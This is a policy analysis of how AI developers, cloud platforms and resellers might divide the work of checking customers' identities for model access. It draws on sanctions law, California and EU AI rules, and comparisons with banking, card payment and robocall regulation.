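The act would settle much of the argument about BIS's authority. It wouldn't necessarily create a duty to verify everyone who uses a hosted model, because Commerce would still have to decide which technology and customers needed a licence. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, JPMorgan said the authorities might have to make Asian cloud providers verify customers to enforce it. Nvidia has already told buyers that it won't sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms.

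A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The two House members who introduced the bill in June focused on rented chips, so it may not help much with misuse of hosted models.

### Sanctions apply to every seller

Sanctions already apply to model access, whether or not these bills pass. The proposed customer identification rule would have applied in addition to existing sanctions and export controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

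US sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to people and companies on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, or to customers in places under a broad embargo. Because the sanctions cover services, it makes little difference whether AWS rents a customer a server or runs a model for it. AWS, Anthropic and OpenRouter each have to comply, and none can transfer the duty to another by contract.

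The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty even if the seller didn't know that its customer was on OFAC's sanctions list. OFAC encourages companies to adopt compliance programmes suited to their risks, but doesn't require them to check passports. A seller can compare customers' names with the list and block connections from embargoed places. Neither step would catch a customer who gave a false name and connected through a server in another country.

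Sanctions also depend on ownership. OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself isn't on any list. If a blocked person owns the investment fund that has a minority stake in Pellworth, American companies can generally still deal with Pellworth. But if the fund buys out the two founders, Pellworth becomes blocked that day, even though nothing in its AWS account changes.

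This is narrower than Anthropic's own ownership restriction. A Chinese parent company may make Pellworth ineligible under Anthropic's regional policy even if the parent isn't on any sanctions list. In that case, sanctions law would allow AWS to provide Claude, and only Anthropic's terms would prohibit it.

Sellers can also be liable when their products reach sanctioned customers through intermediaries. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC nearly $3 million over more than 1,300 apparent violations, many of them involving blocked Russian companies or customers in Crimea. Microsoft had sold much of the software through intermediaries and, according to OFAC, often lacked complete or accurate information about the end customers. The case concerned software licences, but a developer that sells through a reseller without learning who the end customers are runs a similar risk.

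### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model, which it defines as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

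A platform that only hosts someone else's model doesn't fit this definition, but Google both trains frontier models and hosts Claude. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. Read literally, that could require Google to publish a report when it offers a new Claude model. The more natural reading is that Google reports on Gemini and Anthropic reports on Claude.

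SB 53 doesn't require anyone to verify customers, but it could make a voluntary check enforceable. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that only verified organisations could use Mythos, it would have to follow that rule or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The rule would presumably cover access through Bedrock too, unless the framework excluded it. A promise in a blog post or on a help page wouldn't be part of the framework, though a false statement there could cause other legal problems.

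A developer may struggle to comply with SB 53's incident-reporting rule when another company runs its model. Anthropic has to report a critical safety incident involving Claude, but AWS may be the only company that can see what a Bedrock customer did. SB 53 doesn't require AWS, as host, to tell Anthropic.

California's legislature passed a customer identification rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047. The rule would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a powerful model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the later SB 53 doesn't include the rule.

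New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to large companies that train frontier models, so a company that only hosts or resells a model isn't covered. Both laws focus on safety plans and incident reports, and neither has a general requirement to identify customers.

### Who is a provider under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude whether a customer buys it directly, through AWS or from a reseller.

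Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the model's provider. The same reasoning should apply when AWS runs Claude or sells Alibaba's Qwen models under their original names, so hosting them should not make AWS the provider.

A company that modifies a model can become a provider, but usually only after a very large change. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a customer would cross the threshold by using more than 10²⁶ to modify it. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples, uses far less. A company that crosses the threshold is responsible only for its modification.

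The act uses "distributor" for companies that make an AI *system* available, not a model, so the term doesn't cover AWS or OpenRouter when they only offer access to models. Most of a distributor's duties also concern high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care. A company that only passes requests to a model therefore has few duties under the act.

Pellworth is more clearly a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on a model, because its web tool combines Claude with an interface and is sold under Pellworth's name. The act requires Anthropic to give such companies information about what Claude can and can't do, but it doesn't require Pellworth to send Anthropic information about its clients.

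#### Systemic risk and vetted users

The act places further duties on providers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risk. The model's provider must assess and reduce risks from its use as well as its development, and must report serious incidents. Anthropic keeps these duties when AWS runs Claude, even if Anthropic then sees less of what customers do.

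The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists possible safeguards, including limiting API access to vetted users and expanding access gradually. Developers don't have to vet users if other safeguards reduce the risk enough.

The example doesn't distinguish between a developer's own API and a cloud platform's. But if Anthropic relied on customer vetting to make Mythos acceptably safe, it would be hard to justify offering the model to unvetted customers on Bedrock. Anthropic could let AWS do the vetting, but would remain responsible to the Commission for whether it worked. AWS's signature doesn't change that, because Amazon signed as a provider of its own models.

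### Which of Pellworth's checks are compulsory?

None of the laws in the table expressly requires a company to verify every customer's identity. The last column gives examples of optional checks.

| Company | Sanctions | November 2026 chip rule | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Voluntary checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as Anthropic | Apply on every route | Applies if it supplies or controls covered chips abroad | Safety framework and incident reports; New York from January 2027 | Provider; must reduce systemic risks | ID and registry checks; access tiers, unless it relies on them to meet a legal duty |
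| Cloud platform that hosts another company's model | Apply | Applies to its data centres outside the US | Probably no duties for hosting alone | Not a provider through hosting alone | Use forms and proof of identity |
| Aggregator or reseller | Apply | No direct duty unless it controls chips; suppliers may ask about its customers | No duties for resale alone | Few duties if it only passes on requests | Registering end customers with the developer |
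| Company with a product built on a model, such as Pellworth | EU sanctions, and sometimes US ones | The same | None | Downstream provider | Finding out who its clients are |

If Pellworth buys Claude directly, Anthropic has to avoid dealing with a blocked company, but it doesn't have to ask for a founder's passport and may decide that screening the firm's name is enough. When Pellworth uses Claude in Bedrock, AWS and Anthropic must both follow the same sanctions rules, although Anthropic may not know that Pellworth is a customer. The law doesn't require Anthropic's first-time-use form, which is a condition of access.

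If Pellworth applies for Mythos, the checks are much stricter but still come mainly from Anthropic's own rules. A regulator could enforce them only indirectly, for example if Anthropic included them in its California framework or relied on them to reduce systemic risk in the EU.

If Pellworth buys through the reseller Kestrup, Kestrup must also comply with sanctions. EU sanctions apply to Kestrup directly if it is European. Kestrup doesn't have to give Anthropic Pellworth's name or create a user profile unless its contract requires it.

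Pellworth has to obey EU sanctions when it accepts clients for its web tool. Under the EU's main asset-freeze rules, it generally isn't liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was dealing with a listed person. US law is stricter for Anthropic, which can face a civil penalty without knowing that the client exists. Anthropic therefore faces more legal risk than Pellworth if nobody asks who the client is, but only Pellworth can ask.

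## How banking, payments and telephony handle a customer's customer

Banks, card companies and phone companies have dealt with other companies' customers for much longer than AI developers have. A payment or phone call can pass through several companies, and often only the first knows the customer. Regulators and card networks have written detailed rules for these chains, and some of the rules have been in force long enough for their drawbacks to be known.

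### When a bank relies on another bank's checks

Most countries base their money-laundering laws on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Countries may let a bank rely on customer checks that another institution has already done, but the bank keeps "the ultimate responsibility" for them, according to FATF's *Recommendation 17*, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF.

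Suppose Pellworth Security has banked in Copenhagen for ten years and now wants an account in Dublin. The Irish bank could use what the Danish bank had established about who Pellworth is, who ultimately owns or controls it, and why it wants the account. The Irish bank would still have to monitor the account itself, because Recommendation 17 doesn't let it rely on another bank for monitoring.

The Irish bank must also get the facts about Pellworth immediately, so a message saying that the firm had passed wouldn't be enough. It must take steps to ensure that the Danish bank will supply copies of the identity documents on request. The Art of Service's *FATF 40 Recommendations* also requires the Danish bank to be regulated and supervised. Otherwise the Irish bank would have only the Danish bank's word that its checks were any good.

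If the Danish bank failed to notice that a criminal owned Pellworth, a regulator could penalise the Irish bank. The Irish bank might have a contractual claim against the Danish one, but it couldn't defend itself by saying the check was someone else's job. Relying on the Danish bank's check therefore saves the Irish bank some work without reducing its legal risk, so the Irish bank has good reason to be selective about whose checks it accepts.

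Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), a copy of guidance from the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, describes two common arrangements. A bank can rely on another party's identification of the customer, or it can hire a contractor to carry out the bank's own procedure. Anthropic has the second kind of arrangement with Persona Identities, which collects ID documents on its behalf. Anthropic would be relying on AWS if it instead accepted AWS's six-year-old account record as evidence of who Pellworth was.

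Anthropic would have a weaker basis for relying on AWS than the Irish bank has for relying on the Danish one. Supervisors inspect how well banks identify their customers, but no supervisor does the same for Bedrock. The only customer information that AWS's service terms mention sharing is about the customer's use of a model, whereas the Danish bank would have to identify Pellworth and its owners to the Irish bank immediately.

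### Correspondent banking

In correspondent banking, one bank (the correspondent) provides services to another (the respondent), often so that the respondent's customers can send money abroad or in another currency. A large international bank may be the correspondent for thousands of others, according to FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), and it usually has no direct relationship with their customers. An aggregator that buys access to Claude with its own API key is in much the same position as a respondent bank.

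FATF doesn't expect the correspondent to identify those customers. It said so explicitly because the phrase "know your customer's customer" had confused banks. Under CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13*, the correspondent must instead understand the respondent's business, find out its reputation and whether the authorities have investigated it, and assess its controls against money laundering. Senior managers must approve each new relationship, and the correspondent must clearly understand which bank is responsible for what.

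The correspondent then monitors the payments. If one looks unusual, it asks the respondent about that payment and may then ask about the customer behind it. A separate FATF recommendation requires international transfers to carry the names of the sender and the recipient, so the correspondent already knows whom to ask about. A model developer that receives 40 suspicious requests from an aggregator may not have even an account number for whoever sent them.

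Some correspondents let the respondent's customers use the correspondent account directly. FATF has stricter rules for these "payable-through" accounts, requiring the correspondent to be satisfied that the respondent has checked the customers with direct access and can provide the results on request.

#### The Danske case

These rules depend on the respondent telling the truth. The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, had a profitable business serving customers from outside Estonia, many of whom used shell companies to hide who owned the money. The branch moved about $160 billion through US banks for these customers. According to the US Justice Department, Danske misled those banks about the branch's customers and its controls against money laundering. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the banks and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

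New York's financial regulator also fined Deutsche Bank, one of the correspondents, $150 million in July 2020 for failures that included its monitoring of the Estonian branch's account. The fine also covered its dealings with another foreign bank and with the financier Jeffrey Epstein. So a correspondent that has no duty to check each end customer can still be liable if it keeps processing payments that should have made it suspicious.

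Both penalties came years after the payments, too late to stop them, though they may have made other banks more careful. A developer that relied on penalties alone would have a worse problem, because investigators can sometimes trace and freeze money but can't take back exploit code that a model has written.

#### Banks that leave whole regions

Banks can also avoid the risk by refusing the business. FATF calls it "de-risking" when banks cut off entire countries or classes of customer to avoid risks they could have managed. It links this to low profits, large penalties, the cost of compliance and the confusion over customers' customers, among other causes, so strict identity rules explain only part of it. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value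 of payments grew.

De-risking makes it harder for people in the affected countries to receive wages from relatives abroad, trade or collect charitable donations. FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking* warns that de-risking can also reduce transparency and increase exposure to money laundering, because customers who lose their bank may turn to less regulated ways of moving money.

Developers could react the same way to a heavy penalty for every unidentified end customer. Anthropic might decide that a small reseller like Kestrup, the hypothetical company with 500 customers, wasn't worth the risk, or it might stop selling in a country where company records are hard to check. Some of the customers who lost access would probably go to unofficial resellers.

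### Card payments

A shop that takes cards needs a contract with an acquirer, the bank that processes its card sales and pays it the money. Acquirers found it expensive to sign up very small sellers one at a time. A payment facilitator signs up these sellers, known as sponsored merchants, on the acquirer's behalf. It usually also receives their money from the acquirer and passes it on.

Mastercard's June 2026 rules make the acquirer responsible for everything a facilitator or sponsored merchant does or fails to do (Mastercard, 2026). The acquirer can let the facilitator verify that a merchant is a genuine business, keep the records and watch for fraud, but it remains responsible if the facilitator neglects any of these tasks. Visa likewise makes acquirers responsible for overseeing merchants and agents, and for any losses they incur.

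This liability regularly costs acquirers money. If a sponsored merchant takes payment for 1,000 laptops and disappears, the buyers dispute the charges and the acquirer has to return the money. The acquirer can try to recover the money from the facilitator, which may not have it. Visa lets facilitators work only with acquirers that meet a minimum equity requirement (Visa, *Beyond the Acquirer*, 2024), so the acquirer should have enough capital to pay. The indemnities in Anthropic's Bedrock terms instead pass the cost down to the customer.

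#### Records and merchant numbers

A facilitator must keep each merchant's name and address up to date. If the acquirer asks for the records of how the facilitator investigated a merchant, the facilitator must provide them immediately. Each card transaction also includes a number for the facilitator and another for the sponsored merchant.

The merchant number identifies a facilitator's merchant much as an Anthropic user profile identifies a reseller's customer, except that Mastercard makes the number compulsory. An acquirer that notices repeated use of stolen cards can use the number to have one merchant cut off. Facilitators' contracts must allow them to drop a merchant immediately for fraud, including when the acquirer or Mastercard tells them to.

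A dishonest merchant can still run another business's sales through its own account, which the industry calls transaction laundering. Kestrup would do something similar if it attached Pellworth's profile ID to another customer's requests. Mastercard phased in new rules between January and July 2026, according to *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, a blog post by the vendor Cartis Payments. The rules require acquirers and facilitators to scan new merchants for signs of transaction laundering before processing any sales, and to investigate certain warning signs within 72 hours.

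Card companies also share information about merchants they have dropped, through a Mastercard database called MATCH. Acquirers add merchants whose contracts they have ended for reasons such as fraud, and other acquirers have to search the database before they sign up a merchant. An entry normally lasts five years. AI companies don't appear to have a shared ban list like this. A serious drawback is that a merchant listed by mistake may be unable to take cards anywhere until the acquirer that listed it corrects the entry.

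#### Thresholds and chains

Once a sponsored merchant is large enough, it needs a direct contract with the acquirer. As of February 2024, Visa's threshold was $1 million in annual Visa sales. Above that amount, the facilitator could keep processing the merchant's payments, but the acquirer had to become a party to the merchant's contract. Mastercard's June 2025 rules set the threshold at $10 million.

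If Pellworth sold $3 million of reports a year on each network, it would need the acquirer's signature for its Visa sales but probably not for its Mastercard sales.

Both networks make exceptions. Mastercard exempts hospitals, schools, utilities and other types of merchant that have large sales and little reason to disappear. It also waives the threshold if the acquirer supervises the facilitator closely, which includes having read-only access to the facilitator's systems and reviewing at least 5% of its new merchants each month. *Visa Card Brand Rules Update to Payment Facilitation*, an undated consultancy post, describes similar exceptions at Visa for low-risk types of merchant and for merchants with a stable record at their facilitator.

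The thresholds have risen sharply. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, reported an earlier increase at Mastercard from $100,000 to $1 million, so by 2025 its limit was 100 times the original. The networks presumably wouldn't have raised their thresholds if facilitators had caused unmanageable losses. But the networks also earn more when more merchants take cards, and neither rulebook includes figures on how much fraud the rules prevent, so the increases are fairly weak evidence that the system works.

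Neither network lets one facilitator work under another, so there is exactly one company between the acquirer and the merchant, and the acquirer has a contract with it. Model access has no such general limit, so a developer may know only the first company in a longer chain.

Payments firms can sensibly base a threshold on sales volume, because the most an acquirer can lose grows with the merchant's sales. Spending would be a poor guide to the danger from an AI customer. A company that spends €2 million a year on a customer-service chatbot is much less worrying than someone who spends €200 on a model that can break into a hospital's network. Anthropic and OpenAI already tie their strictest checks to what a model can do, whatever the customer spends.

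Card networks also have market-wide authority that no AI developer has. Mastercard can impose the same rules on every acquirer that takes its cards, including those that compete with each other, while Anthropic can set terms for Claude but not for a competitor's model such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Robocalls

A robocall is an automated call, usually with a recorded message. Many are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, but scammers also use them because they can call millions of people cheaply. One call may pass through several phone companies. Each knows the company that handed it the call, known as its upstream provider, but may know nothing about the caller.

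The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) addresses this with the Robocall Mitigation Database, a list of phone companies. According to the FCC, a company must file a plan for reducing robocalls and certify how it authenticates caller IDs, and other companies may accept calls only from those that have filed. The filings are public, partly so that phone companies can check on each other.

Phone companies also attach a digital signature to calls under the STIR/SHAKEN system. The signature includes a grade for how much the signing company knows. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer is entitled to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. Anthropic's user profiles have no comparable grade for how well a reseller knows its customer.

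When someone reports an illegal call, an industry group can trace it to its source by asking each phone company in turn where it got the call. This works even though no single company knew the call's full route at the time.

#### Knowing the upstream provider

Phone companies must already know their upstream providers, but they have a lot of freedom in how they do so. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed more specific rules. Companies would have to run five kinds of baseline check before they sign or renew an agreement with an upstream provider, and again when they learn something new about it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. They would also have to keep records of the checks. The proposal would expand the duty from high-volume traffic to all illegal calls, according to National Law Review's *FCC’s KYUP FNPRM Signals a Further Shift Toward Prescriptive Robocall Compliance Obligations*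 (2026).

Under another proposal, the company that has the relationship with the end user would decide the grade on the signature, even if it is only a reseller, according to TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted*. (Despite the title, the FCC had adopted a proposal, not final rules.) The change makes sense because a larger phone company that signs calls for a reseller's customers may be vouching for people it has never heard of. But it also depends on resellers to grade their own customers' calls honestly.

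In a proposal on customer checks, the FCC asked whether phone companies should have an independent auditor verify their compliance, and whether downstream companies should share liability for a failed check, according to Wiley's *FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules*. Mintz (2026) wrote in July that the agency used to concentrate on the individuals who made illegal calls and now increasingly pursues the companies that carry those calls.

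#### Cutting off a phone company

The FCC's strongest sanction is to remove a company from the database. Other companies may then no longer accept its calls, which effectively disconnects it from the US phone network. On 25 August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies at once (Wiley, *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2025). Any honest customers of those companies would have lost service too, unless their provider had another way to connect calls.

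A register is only useful if its entries are true. Since 5 February 2026, companies have had to update changed information within 10 days, and the base fine for a false filing is $10,000, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Fines Robocall Filers Up to $10K for Database Shenanigans* (2026). A company that profits from scam calls could treat the fine as a business expense, although the FCC can impose it again for each day the violation continues.

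A narrower order had the clearest measured success. In July 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying calls from one fake car warranty operation, which had made more than five billion robocalls in three months of 2021. A year later the FCC reported that car warranty calls had fallen by 99%.

The total number of robocalls has hardly changed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021, when the database rules took effect, and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include legal calls, so they don't measure fraud well. But they suggest that cutting off a known source is effective against that source, while other callers carry on or find a new phone company.

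AI developers would find it harder to start a trace. The victim of a scam call knows when it came, so the industry group can trace that call back. A hospital whose network goes down cannot tell whether the attacker used Claude, let alone through which reseller. Someone usually has to notice the misuse from the requests themselves.

Developers do have one advantage, in that a reseller they cut off has few other suppliers. A phone company that loses one partner may find dozens of others willing to carry its calls, but a reseller that loses its Anthropic account can get Claude only from a few cloud platforms or from another reseller.

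### Design features that recur

The same few features appear in different forms in all three industries. The last column of the table gives the closest existing practice in model access.

| Feature | Banking | Card payments | US telephony | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for an intermediary's failure | Relying bank answers for the other bank's checks | Acquirer answers for facilitator and merchant | Mostly each company for its own duties | Each seller under sanctions law; otherwise depends on the contract |
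| Records on request | Identity documents, details of odd payments | Facilitator's files on a merchant | Source of a suspicious call | Anthropic may question its direct customers |
| Threshold for stricter treatment | Risk of the customer or respondent bank | Sales volume and type of business | Call volume, under the present duty | Capability of the model |
| Registration of intermediaries | Licence and supervision | Registration with the card network | Robocall Mitigation Database | No shared register |
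| Removal of bad intermediaries | Loss of account or licence | Deregistration by the network | Removal from the database | Each supplier closes its own accounts |
| Identifier on each transaction | Names of sender and recipient | Facilitator and merchant numbers | Signature with a grade | Optional profile or safety identifier |

Most of these features are of little use alone. An acquirer that was liable for its facilitators but couldn't see their files would pay for losses it couldn't prevent. A right to see the files doesn't help much if nothing in the transaction shows which file to ask for. The FCC's database would have little effect if companies could still accept calls from those the FCC had removed from it.

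Removing an intermediary hurts its honest customers, and the industries differ in how often they must do it. When Mastercard deregisters a facilitator, all of its merchant contracts end immediately. But because each merchant has its own number, an acquirer can deal with most fraud one merchant at a time and reserve deregistration for facilitators that are themselves dishonest or careless.

In all three industries, the company at the top of the chain has to choose its intermediaries carefully, be able to find out who was behind a particular transaction, and stop doing business with an intermediary that fails. It generally doesn't have to check every end customer itself. Anthropic and OpenAI already go further than this for their restricted cyber models. For ordinary models, they often have less information about the end customer than a correspondent bank, which at least receives a name with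 each payment.

The rules in all three industries also bind competitors. A facilitator that asks merchants for company documents loses few of them to a rival that asks for nothing, because the rival's acquirer must follow the same network rules. Kestrup has no such protection against resellers that ask fewer questions.

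## Ways to divide responsibility between developer, platform and reseller

Any rule on customer checks has to specify which company in the chain does them and who is liable when they fail. Two detailed research proposals cover a related business, renting out AI chips.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers, which rent out computing power, to identify any customer renting enough to train a frontier model. The customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, list its directors and name everyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. The provider would check the answers against government registers, ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting it to.

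If the investment fund behind Pellworth Security, the hypothetical Danish firm, held 30% of the firm's shares and belonged entirely to one person, this check would reveal that person's name. None of the published steps for ordinary models requires it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers four jobs: securing the models in their data centres, keeping records, verifying customers and cutting off those who break the rules. According to the paper, providers could easily close a customer's account, but couldn't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. AWS runs the models on Amazon Bedrock itself, so in June 2026 it was able to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and leave other Claude models running.

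Both proposals leave out access to hosted models. Egan and Heim covered the development of AI systems, but not the computing power that runs them for customers. Heim and colleagues also excluded ready-made models, though they thought the same four jobs could help if governments wanted to regulate those models. The omission matters because the two groups of customers are very different. The typical customer in these papers is a company like Anthropic that rents thousands of chips. There are few such customers, and Egan and Heim point out that orders of that size usually go through a sales team, whereas more than 100,000 organisations can call a model on Bedrock without speaking to anyone.

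*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a more recent proposal that covers AI supply chains in general, argues for dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution to a risk, knowledge of it, control over it and ability to prevent it. These are sensible tests for customer checks too, but they leave out financial incentives. A company with the facts and the power to act may still check badly if it earns money from customers who would fail the checks, or if somebody else pays for the misuse.

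### The developer verifies everyone

The developer could verify every customer itself, whichever route the customer buys through. OpenAI came closest to this with o3 in 2025, when it made OpenRouter's customers bring a key from their own OpenAI account and required at least some of them to verify their organisation. If OpenAI or Anthropic verified customers for all its models and on every route, a customer would face the same standard wherever it bought them. A firm banned from the direct service couldn't simply return through Bedrock, because the developer would have to approve that account too. The developer also knows most about what its model can do, and its reputation suffers if the model helps someone attack a hospital.

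If each developer verified its own customers, the checks would burden customers more than developers. A company that uses models from five developers would have to go through five checks, and many companies buy through a cloud platform to avoid dealing with a new supplier. The price of the checks probably isn't the main obstacle. If each one cost €20 in fees and staff time, verifying 100,000 organisations would cost €2 million, which a large developer could afford.

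A developer could reduce that burden by verifying a company once and letting it link its cloud accounts, as Anthropic already does for approved security firms. The developer wouldn't need to see any prompts, so a customer who chose Bedrock for privacy would reveal its name but not its data. This seems a good answer for companies that have an account to link, but it doesn't cover the clients of Pellworth's web tool, who have none. "Everyone" can't realistically include every user of every product built on a model, and someone who wants to avoid the developer's check can look for a product with looser checks.

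Verification by the developer also leaves enforcement to the platform. Anthropic would know who Pellworth was, but on Bedrock it would still need AWS to notice the misuse and stop it. Anthropic also has some reason to be lenient because it earns money from the customers it admits, though it has more to lose from a scandal than a small reseller does.

### The company closest to the customer verifies

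Kestrup, the hypothetical reseller with 500 customers, could check Pellworth more easily than Anthropic could. It already sends Pellworth invoices and may have spoken to its founders. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how knowledge of risks stays with individual companies in a supply chain, probably because of commercial confidentiality. If companies don't share what they know, it makes sense to give the duty to verify customers to the company that has the information. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have applied the same idea to foreign resellers of cloud services.

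A reseller has the most to gain from a lax check. Kestrup takes in €4,000 a year from an average customer, so if it keeps 10%, it earns €400. Suppose a proper check costs €50 per applicant and drives away one honest applicant in ten. Kestrup's expected first-year profit then falls from €400 per applicant to €310, and it gains nothing from the check unless somebody would have caught it skipping one. If it skips the check and admits an attacker, it still earns €400, and the hospital bears the loss.

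Supporters of this approach can reply that penalties change incentives, and banking offers some evidence. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Customers also became more evasive. A single fine of that size can't have frightened large banks much by itself, so they were probably reacting to the fact that regulators had started enforcing the law.

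Unlike the Bank of Boston, Kestrup could easily close and reopen under another name, because its main assets are a website and an API key. Penalties would therefore work only on resellers that want to stay in business for years. For the others, the upstream supplier has to decide whether to sell to them at all.

### The platform verifies and the developer stays liable

A cloud platform is much harder to close and reopen than a reseller, and it usually knows more about its customers than the developer does. Heim and colleagues found that compute providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and sometimes government identity documents. The providers also control the accounts. If AWS verified Pellworth once, that check could cover Claude, GPT-6 Astra and every other model on Bedrock.

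*Beyond Training* (2026) applies a light version of this idea to hosted models. The company that serves the API would verify each customer's account identity, but wouldn't run the full checks that regulated businesses do. It would also keep request logs that link back to the customer and open them to regulators or auditors under documented procedures. One of the paper's examples is AWS's system of logins and permissions and the service that records account activity. Those tools show which account sent a request but don't prove who opened the account, so this proposal would make investigations easier but wouldn't keep many impostors out.

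The second half of the arrangement comes from banking, where a bank may rely on another bank's identification of a customer but remains responsible for it. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could penalise Anthropic if AWS admitted a customer that Anthropic's rules exclude. Anthropic would then have a strong reason to ask how AWS checks customers and to stop selling through a platform that checks them badly.

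Anthropic could fairly object that it would be paying for mistakes it can't see. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information compute providers routinely collect. They thought reliable identification would require a more rigorous process, aimed at the few customers with very large workloads. AWS would still keep its share of the revenue from customers it shouldn't have admitted.

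A developer and a platform can divide some of the responsibility by contract. Anthropic, for example, could set a minimum check for AWS to run on customers, inspect a random sample of new accounts, and require compensation when AWS skips a step. If AWS follows every step and an impostor still gets through, Anthropic would bear the cost, which seems right because Anthropic chose the steps. But a developer may not be able to get such terms. Heim and colleagues name AWS and Google Cloud as Anthropic's strategic partners, and a developer that depends on a platform for computing power may hesitate to sue it.

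A regulator that adopted this arrangement would need to give developers the right to inspect the platform's customer checks, because without that right the arrangement would mainly determine who is blamed when those checks fail.

### The strictest checks are for the most capable models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers vet people who want access to a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The developer would first decide which uses justify access by weighing the benefits against the ways an attacker might exploit the model. It would then check applicants' identity and trustworthiness, and penalise those who let unauthorised people use a registered account. The paper compares this approach with the US guidance for companies that make synthetic DNA, which recommends confirming that a customer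 is "a legitimate member of the scientific community".

Anthropic and OpenAI already work roughly this way for their cyber models. Most customers never show identification, and the developer can spend two weeks reviewing an applicant who wants to do professional offensive security work. The same effort is hard to justify for a firm that summarises invoices, because a mistake about it does little damage.

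*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework, apparently Nvidia's, that uses a different trigger, calling for know-your-customer screening of "users with high output needs". That might catch someone who copies a model by collecting its answers in bulk from a single account. But it would miss the networks Anthropic described in February 2026, whose accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, as well as an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

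Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split large sums across several days or accounts. An attacker could similarly use ordinary Claude for the parts of an operation that look innocent and another developer's model for the rest. A threshold based on capability also becomes outdated quickly. In December 2026, OpenRouter still told customers to bring their own key for o3-pro, but not for the far stronger GPT-6 Astra Pro.

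Egan and Heim faced the same difficulty with computing power and suggested a threshold that government and industry would review regularly. They also thought a tiered system was possible, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above the threshold. Light checks would help with hosted models too. If AWS has confirmed at least a company name for each ordinary account, investigators can start with those names when they find that several accounts are coordinated.

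This division depends on the safeguards on the ordinary tier. In Anthropic's own test, those safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at a cyber operation, which makes light checks on ordinary customers look reasonable. If a new jailbreak let 20 of the 50 through, Anthropic would in effect be selling a restricted capability to unvetted customers. The developer also has a financial incentive to move models from the restricted tier to the ordinary one, because doing so brings in customers. An outside reviewer would be more useful for checking that choice of tier than for checking Anthropic's decision about Pellworth.

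### A regulator licenses intermediaries

Governments could instead decide who may sell access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something close to this for computing power. Cloud providers would log access under each user's identity and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified users. A licensing system could let only approved users train frontier models. Heim and colleagues mention chartering or registration as ways to enforce security rules on the providers themselves, much as a US bank needs a charter before it can take insured deposits.

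Neither paper proposes licences for companies that resell hosted models, but extending the idea to them would be fairly simple. Kestrup and OpenRouter would need a licence, developers and platforms could sell only to licensed resellers, and inspectors would test whether each reseller's checks worked. Kestrup would no longer lose customers to a licensed competitor that asked them for no information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which in AI, and a public register would also help fill that gap.

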